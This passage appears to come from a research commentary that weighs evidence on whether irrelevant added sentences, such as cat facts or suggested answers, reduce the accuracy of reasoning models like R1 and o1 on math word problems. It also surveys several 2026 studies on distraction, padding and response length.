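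The single-sentence results avoid this problem but involve few errors. An error rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is between three and four mistakes, so doubling it adds fewer than four more. Accuracy fell by at least 32 percentage points in Mor and colleagues' experiment, compared with 1.5 points here.

One of the three printed examples also appears to mark a correct answer as an error. In the problem, Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. The paper shows the model's answer for Bob's weight changing from 171.43 to 160 pounds after the text is added. But 160 is correct for the problem as printed, since Jim would weigh 40 pounds and 160 − 120 = 40, which is a quarter of 160.

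The additions may also make answers longer, and so more expensive. With an added sentence, 28.0% of responses from R1, 26.4% from OpenAI's o1 and 16.8% from OpenAI's o3-mini were more than one and a half times as long as before. Rajeev and colleagues do not report how often this happens when a model answers the unaltered problem twice.

### Particular words or general distraction?

The experiment doesn't show that the models relied on particular words, because it didn't test matched sentences, such as a remark about dogs instead of cats or a number other than 175. It also doesn't show that added text generally distracts the models, since the sentence about cats left R1's error rate unchanged.

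The clearest evidence that the content of the added text mattered comes from a geometry problem whose answer is 61. When a question suggesting 175 followed the problem, R1 answered 175 and cited the suggestion as part of its reason. This resembles Jia and Liang's finding that wrong answers usually came from the added sentence. However, a suggested answer is more relevant to the problem than a fact about cats. Repeating the test with several suggested numbers would show whether the wrong answers match the suggestions.

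*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) provides better controls. It compares clauses that only seem to affect a calculation with filler clauses of the same length that contain the same numbers. A difference in accuracy between the two must then come from how the model interprets the clause. Padding the problems lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points when models answered directly and 1.6 when they reasoned step by step, so length alone had little effect.

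*TEMPER* (2026) reports a similar contrast for rewritten problems. Emotional versions lowered accuracy, but versions that were only wordier barely changed it. In *DAGGER* (2026), distracting statements lowered reasoning models' accuracy by 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points. The most harmful statements gave quantities for people or things related to the subject of the problem, which are easy to confuse with the quantities needed to solve it. These results suggest that the meaning of the added text affects accuracy, but they don't isolate the effect of single words.

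Added text may also have a more general effect. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that irrelevant context changed how much models wrote when solving the same problems. In the long-input tests, Qwen3-32B's written reasoning only briefly mentioned and dismissed the irrelevant text. This is a difficult case for the insertion test because the reasoning would pass a simple word check, yet a reader would not learn from it that the added text had changed the length of the response.

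Some models are much more easily distracted than others. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that added material, ranging from random documents to misleading near-matches, reduced performance by up to 80%, and that using more computation when answering made results worse. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the models tested remained stable on short logic problems with 32 irrelevant rules added. Two reasoning models, gpt-oss:20b and phi4-reasoning:plus, still answered every problem correctly with 128 irrelevant rules, while a third, deepseek-r1:14b, was only 65% accurate with 64 irrelevant rules.
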